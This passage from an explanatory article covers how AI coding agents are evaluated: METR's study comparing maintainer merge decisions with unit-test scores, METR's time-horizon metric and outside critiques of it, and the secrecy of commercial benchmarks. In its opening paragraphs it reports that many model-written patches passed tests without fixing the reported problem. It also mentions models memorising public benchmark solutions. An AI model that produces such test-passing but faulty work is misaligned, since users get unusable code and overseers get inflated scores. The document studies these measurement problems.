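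METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated most of the others as nearly ready, so the disagreement was largely about finishing touches. METR used the 68% as a baseline and divided every merge rate by it. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%.

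Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the model-written patches that passed the tests. The models' scores were 24 points lower on average when maintainers decided than when the unit tests did, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. (The yardstick has a standard error of about 7 points itself, with only 47 human patches behind it, and METR's error bars leave this out.)

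The maintainers gave a reason for each rejection. Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the reported problem even though they passed the tests. Patches from newer Claude models had fewer of the serious faults, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. METR found weak evidence that test scores were rising faster than maintainers' scores, by about 10 points a year. The difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best of their time.

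The agents had one attempt and no instructions about the projects' standards, whereas a human developer can respond to a reviewer's comments and try again, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work. METR also made the agents' task easier by asking the maintainers not to reject a patch for lacking tests of its own. Even so, an agent that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified will probably close fewer than 60% of a team's own issues.

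The 31 failed patches covered 27 tasks, and METR found only one task where the tests had rejected a patch the maintainers would accept. In its audits, OpenAI had found serious faults in 59% of the tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. The two results are compatible, because a patch that fails an unfair test can still be bad. Removing every faulty task from a benchmark might therefore raise agents' scores by less than the number of faults suggests.

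A compromise that takes less work is to have experts write the grading rules once. Cognition, which makes Devin, asked open-source maintainers for detailed criteria of mergeable code and built a benchmark from them. An agent gets points for each criterion it meets but scores zero for the task if it misses an essential one. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October, in which the reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. This version separates models much better. Six that had scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on the previous version now range from 23.9% to 45.5%, with Claude Opus 5.5 in first place. A conflict of interest remains, because Cognition sells a coding agent and also decides what good code is.

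### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a length of time instead of a percentage. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. An agent with a four-hour horizon may spend only ten minutes on a task that takes a person four hours, whether it succeeds or fails.

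METR has people with the right expertise do the tasks and times them. It then runs agents on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The usual form of the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the chance is one half. Take an agent with a horizon of 12 hours and, for illustration, a β of 1. It would succeed at 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The same agent therefore has an 80% horizon of only three hours, which is the more useful figure for someone who needs the work done reliably.

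This scale can be extended with harder tasks without starting over. In November 2026, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

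The update's full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure", a problem that had been visible for months. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs both tasks that the agent usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. METR (2026) had enlarged its collection of tasks in January, but few were too hard for the newest models. When an agent passes nearly every task, the 50% point lies beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends on how the curve is extended to lengths where there are hardly any data.

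Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, partly because the human times for long tasks are often guesses. The estimates also began to depend more on the choice of statistical method. Also in March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less.

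Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Two timed attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, and the horizon may have doubled by the time someone has paid for that work.

Work that no test can check is harder to evaluate, so METR's November update includes more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues still found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, and that they usually match or beat skilled humans on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. A time horizon of 27 hours on work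 with checkable answers doesn't necessarily mean that a model can do a day of research planning.

Two outside analyses tested the time-horizon scale. One, Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Doublings of the horizon in different years may therefore not represent equal progress.

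*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined METR's figures for how long tasks take humans. METR averages only the successful human attempts at a task, and counting the failed ones raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times are all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. The trend is much better established than the horizon of any one model. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

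### Secrecy or outside checks

METR may have used stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test this because METR has not released the necessary data, which he requests in the post.

SWE-bench Pro has the same conflict within a single benchmark. Outsiders found the faults in the public set because they could read its tasks, tests and code, but that access also made it possible for models to memorise solutions. The commercial set is far better protected, but it came from the same process of rewriting and checking. Nobody outside Scale AI can check whether 30% of its 276 tasks are broken too, so a low score there may reflect weak agents or bad tests.

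Private code is also expensive to obtain, which tends to keep such benchmarks small. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, September 2026) presented tasks from companies' private code, such as billing and tax calculations. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, resolved 38.8%. Specific Labs ran each of eight agents eight times on every task, for a total of 640 attempts, but on only ten tasks. The standard error of the best agent's score would be about 5 points if all the tasks were equally difficult, but about 15 if the agent always passed some tasks and always failed the others, because repeating them would then add no information.

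Companies' internal benchmarks are the most secret. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and its predecessor 68.5%. OpenAI gave no results for competitors' models and did not describe how it chose or checked the tasks. Readers have to trust the company about the tasks, the grading and the score, much as viewers had to trust Cognition about the Upwork video.

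Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for both public and internal benchmarks. Anyone who publishes a score should also publish how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what checks they made for leaks, and a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark if there is one. A company could disclose most of this without revealing any tasks. Readers would still depend on the company's honesty, but they could see where its answers were vague or missing.

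Fresh tasks avoid part of the conflict because they don't have to be kept secret. Anyone can inspect a SWE-rebench task on the day a model attempts it. This protection ends when developers train the next model on newer data, so someone has to keep paying for new tasks and for people to check them.
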